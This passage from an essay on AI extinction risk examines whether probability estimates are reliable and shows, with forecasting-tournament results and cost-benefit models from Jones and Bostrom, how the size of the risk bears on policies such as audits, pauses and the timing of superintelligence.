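Defenders of explicit probabilities reply that policymakers have to judge how likely something is, whether in numbers or in words, and that numbers are clearer. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they would assign to phrases such as "probably" and "little chance", their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion.

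Putting numbers on beliefs can also show that they are inconsistent. For example, a woman might put the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. She might also give a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that blacks out the United States for a day, and say that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. To be consistent, her present estimate must be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times what she said. If she had only called extinction "very unlikely" and the attack "unlikely", neither she nor anyone else would have noticed the inconsistency.

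Changes in an estimate can be useful too. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by February 11, while some newspapers were still saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24. This example shows that estimates can be informative about an uncertain event. It doesn't show that they are informative about an event like human extinction, because countries had invaded their neighbours many times before and everyone could check the answer within weeks.

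Several readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that unreliable estimates are no reason to think the risk is small. Inferring safety from them would be the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy again. Narayanan and Kapoor do not quite make that inference. They say that anyone who wants to restrict AI must justify the estimate behind the restriction. But they also call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". That is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, so it needs the kind of support they say other people's forecasts lack.

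### The record on AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor are more comfortable with forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark scores, because these come true or fail within a few years. They warn that a milestone can mean less than its name suggests. When they wrote, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

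The Forecasting Research Institute has checked how well participants in its 2022 tournament predicted such milestones. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. These questions cover AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. According to the institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall.

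Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Their logarithmic scores would be −3.8 and −2.5, far worse than the −0.7 for a forecast of 50%. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. In 2026 the institute judged from newer benchmark results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

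A few AI benchmarks are a small test of forecasters, and the results are not independent. The reasoning models that arrived in September 2024 improved scores on many benchmarks at once, so a forecaster who didn't foresee them would have been wrong several times for one reason. Still, the errors are all in the same direction, and they weaken the case for trusting superforecasters over AI experts on how soon powerful AI will arrive.

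The surprises are much weaker evidence about what superintelligence would do than about when it will arrive. A superforecaster might give superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving this century and a 2% chance of causing extinction if it does, which makes the total risk 0.4%. If the surprises persuade him to raise the first figure to 80%, the total rises to 1.6%. To reach 10%, he would also have to decide that superintelligence is more dangerous than he thought, and olympiad results give him no reason to.

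The institute also checked whether the forecasters who were most accurate on the near-term questions had different views on extinction, and found no clear relationship. If they had been consistently more or less worried than the rest, that would have been a modest reason to move towards their view. Without such a pattern, forecasters' near-term accuracy is no basis for choosing between the tournament's high and low estimates.

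### A range instead of a number

If the evidence can't support a single figure, a person might give a range, which philosophers and statisticians call *imprecise probability*. In the standard theory, someone who puts the chance of rain at 5% to 40% has no single fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. She would buy it below 5 cents and sell it above 40, but need not do either at prices in between. Narayanan and Kapoor note that scoring rules assume the forecaster has one true figure in mind, whereas her real belief about AI is probably a wide range.

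Giving a probability as a range shows how well supported the estimate is. A person may give a 50% chance both to heads on a coin she has tossed a thousand times and to an unfamiliar tennis player winning tomorrow, but she would widen the estimate to 20–80% only for the player. The ends of the range also need justification, and explaining why the risk from AI can't exceed 40% is no easier than explaining why it is 10%.

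The philosopher Adam Elga raised another objection in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). A woman with a range of 10% to 80% for some event is offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses her $10 if the event happens and wins her $15 if it doesn't. The second wins her $15 if the event happens and loses her $10 if it doesn't. Each bet looks bad at one end of her range, so the theory lets her refuse both. Yet taking both would earn her $5 whatever happened. Some defenders of ranges answer that she should plan for the two bets together. Either way, anyone using a range needs an extra rule for choosing when different actions look best at its two ends.

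Michael Nielsen rejects the single number for a different reason. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he calls the idea of a "probability of doom" badly misleading, because humanity can make some choices that make disaster almost inevitable and others that make it extremely unlikely. He became frustrated when he heard people at AI companies use the term fatalistically, as if their own decisions didn't affect the probability.

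A forecaster can answer much of this objection by giving conditional probabilities instead of one figure, such as the earlier example's 5% if governments enforce careful testing and 35% if they don't. But "no precautions" is hard to define for AI. With an asteroid, one can calculate the risk if nobody tries to deflect it. AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of building a product people will buy, so there is no obvious future in which they make AI more capable and do nothing about safety.

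A forecast can also change the risk it describes. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, observes that a strong enough argument for the danger will probably lead people to avert it. Suppose the risk would be 30% if nobody published an estimate, and that each percentage point in a published estimate prompts governments to reduce the risk by half a point. Publishing 30% would then lower the true risk to 15%. The only estimate that remains correct after publication is 20%, because 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 20. A low risk found later may therefore be the result of a high forecast rather than evidence against it.

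### When the size of the risk affects the decision

A decision-maker doesn't always need to know which estimate is right. In the simplest case, a precaution that would remove a danger completely is worth taking if

p × L > C,

where p is the probability of the loss, L is its size and C is the cost of the precaution. A household that could lose a $300,000 house should pay up to $3,000 for full protection if the chance of a fire is 1%, and up to $60,000 if it is 20%. A $500 precaution is worth buying in both cases. One that costs $10,000 is worth buying only in the second.

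Most precautions against AI would remove only part of the risk. A precaution that removes a share s of it is worth taking when p × s × L > C, or equivalently when p > C / (s × L). The table applies this to two invented policies, with the loss from a catastrophe set at $1,000 trillion, somewhat less than ten years of world output.

| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if the risk is above |
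|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of AI companies | $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A long ban on superintelligence | $50 trillion | 50% | 10% |

People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 20% should both support the audits without first settling their disagreement, but they should disagree about the ban. Someone whose own estimate is a range from 1% to 20% should likewise support the audits but can't decide on the ban, because the audits are justified at every figure in that range and the ban only at some. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about unreliable numbers is therefore most serious for expensive policies, which are also the ones they most want governments to avoid.

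The share s can be just as uncertain as p, and it may be negative. For example, a ban could move development to secret military laboratories and leave the world less safe. If it did, a higher risk would be a stronger reason against the ban. Two people who both put the risk at 20% can therefore recommend opposite policies if they disagree about s.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The formula gives strange results when L is extremely large, as it is for people who count all the future lives that extinction would prevent. If there could be ten quadrillion of them, then lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives on average, and the formula ranks almost any project with a conceivable link to human survival above a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God however unlikely his existence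 is, because the reward would be infinite.

One problem is that nobody can tell whether a probability should be one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion, yet the conclusion depends on which it is. Another is that an action often has an equally tiny probability of the opposite effect. For example, a project meant to prevent extinction has some minute chance of causing it. Some philosophers respond by ignoring probabilities below a certain level. Others put an upper limit on how good or bad any outcome can be, which also limits L.

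This objection is a good one against people who admit that the danger is tiny but still demand enormous sacrifices, but it doesn't apply to anyone who puts the risk at 1% or more. Engineers routinely protect nuclear power stations against failures with a one in 10,000 chance, and nobody accuses them of Pascal's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the most drastic measures, think extinction is the likely outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger objection to them is that their estimate lacks support.

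### Growth against extinction

The table of policies treats the benefits of superintelligence as a single cost of giving it up. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how large that cost is. His first model is a society that can use a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption per person by g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should continue as long as

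δ × v < g.

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss from continuing is 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should continue. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. With the same growth and risk, society should stop when v reaches 10.

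How soon that happens depends on the γ from the interest-rate formula, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, v rises so slowly that people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer with a total extinction risk of about 33%. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, whatever γ is, because 2% × 6 is already more than 10%.

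Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction when people start using the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
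| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1% for infinite consumption is low because, when γ is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as people get richer. The average American has already reached six-sevenths of it. Infinite consumption can add only the last seventh, so it would justify a risk of at most 1/7 if her consumption would otherwise stay the same. But ordinary growth of 2% would give her half of that gain anyway, if later years count for less to her, so the justifiable risk is at most half of 1/7, or 7.1%.

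Longer lives have no such ceiling in the model. If AI halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to between a quarter and a third, even for cautious people. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction are "in the same units", because both raise the chance of staying alive.

Someone who believes the 3% estimate from the tournament's AI experts and someone who believes the surveyed researchers' 10% would both accept the gamble if γ is 2 and AI halves the death rate. If AI brings only 10% growth, the first would still accept it but the second would refuse. If γ is 3, both would refuse. In this model, AI's effect on health and how much people value wealth can affect the decision as much as the disputed probability does.

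Jones says he aims to explore these trade-offs, not to decide whether to shut AI down, and he acknowledges two limits of his model. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is worse because nobody would be left to recover. It also omits the option of waiting until AI is safer. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Tom Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include pauses. In 2025 Houlden corrected an error in his code, and the results now favour a pause for some values where they previously did not.

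Spending money could also reduce the risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), a set of Jones's slides, lists a later paper of his on how much to spend. His figures suggest the amount could be large. If a life is worth $10 million, as he assumes for a middle-aged American, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person.

### When to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the value of longer lives much further. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive today will die without a cure for ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could keep their yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability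 x, it still raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Launching now or never are not the only options, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. In his simplest model of this, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above

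(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch once it reaches about 19%. Starting from 50%, they would wait a little over nine years. Waiting another year would then cut the risk by less than two percentage points, while about 2.5% of the population would die during that year.

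If safety work halves the risk every year, the best choice under the formula is to wait until the risk falls to about 3%. But if safety work lowers the risk by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at a risk of 69%, because too many people would die before the system became much safer. Bostrom adds several refinements, such as caring less about the distant future or valuing the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. These usually lengthen the wait but don't change the overall pattern. He advises developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use, since researchers will learn most about its safety once they can test the real system.

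In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the acceleration he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65. Bostrom does not recommend launching superintelligence whenever the risk is below 97%, and he writes that his analysis does not imply a policy by itself. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret programmes or become permanent. But his models do favour speed in many cases because of their assumptions.

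Some readers objected that the 97% figure would equally justify a deal that killed 97% of people so that the rest could live for centuries. The arithmetic allows this, since Bostrom says his probability can also stand for the share of people who die. He replied that the simple model only shows what raises average life expectancy, not what is acceptable. His models also measure only the length and quality of lives. A world where people lived comfortably for 1,400 years under machines they could never overrule would count as a success, though it is catastrophic by the definition used here.

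The most important assumption is that only people alive today count. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of reducing extinction risk too, but left that out for length. He has argued elsewhere that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count equally. If humanity could otherwise last another million years, waiting a century would use up only 0.01% of that time, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.01 percentage points.
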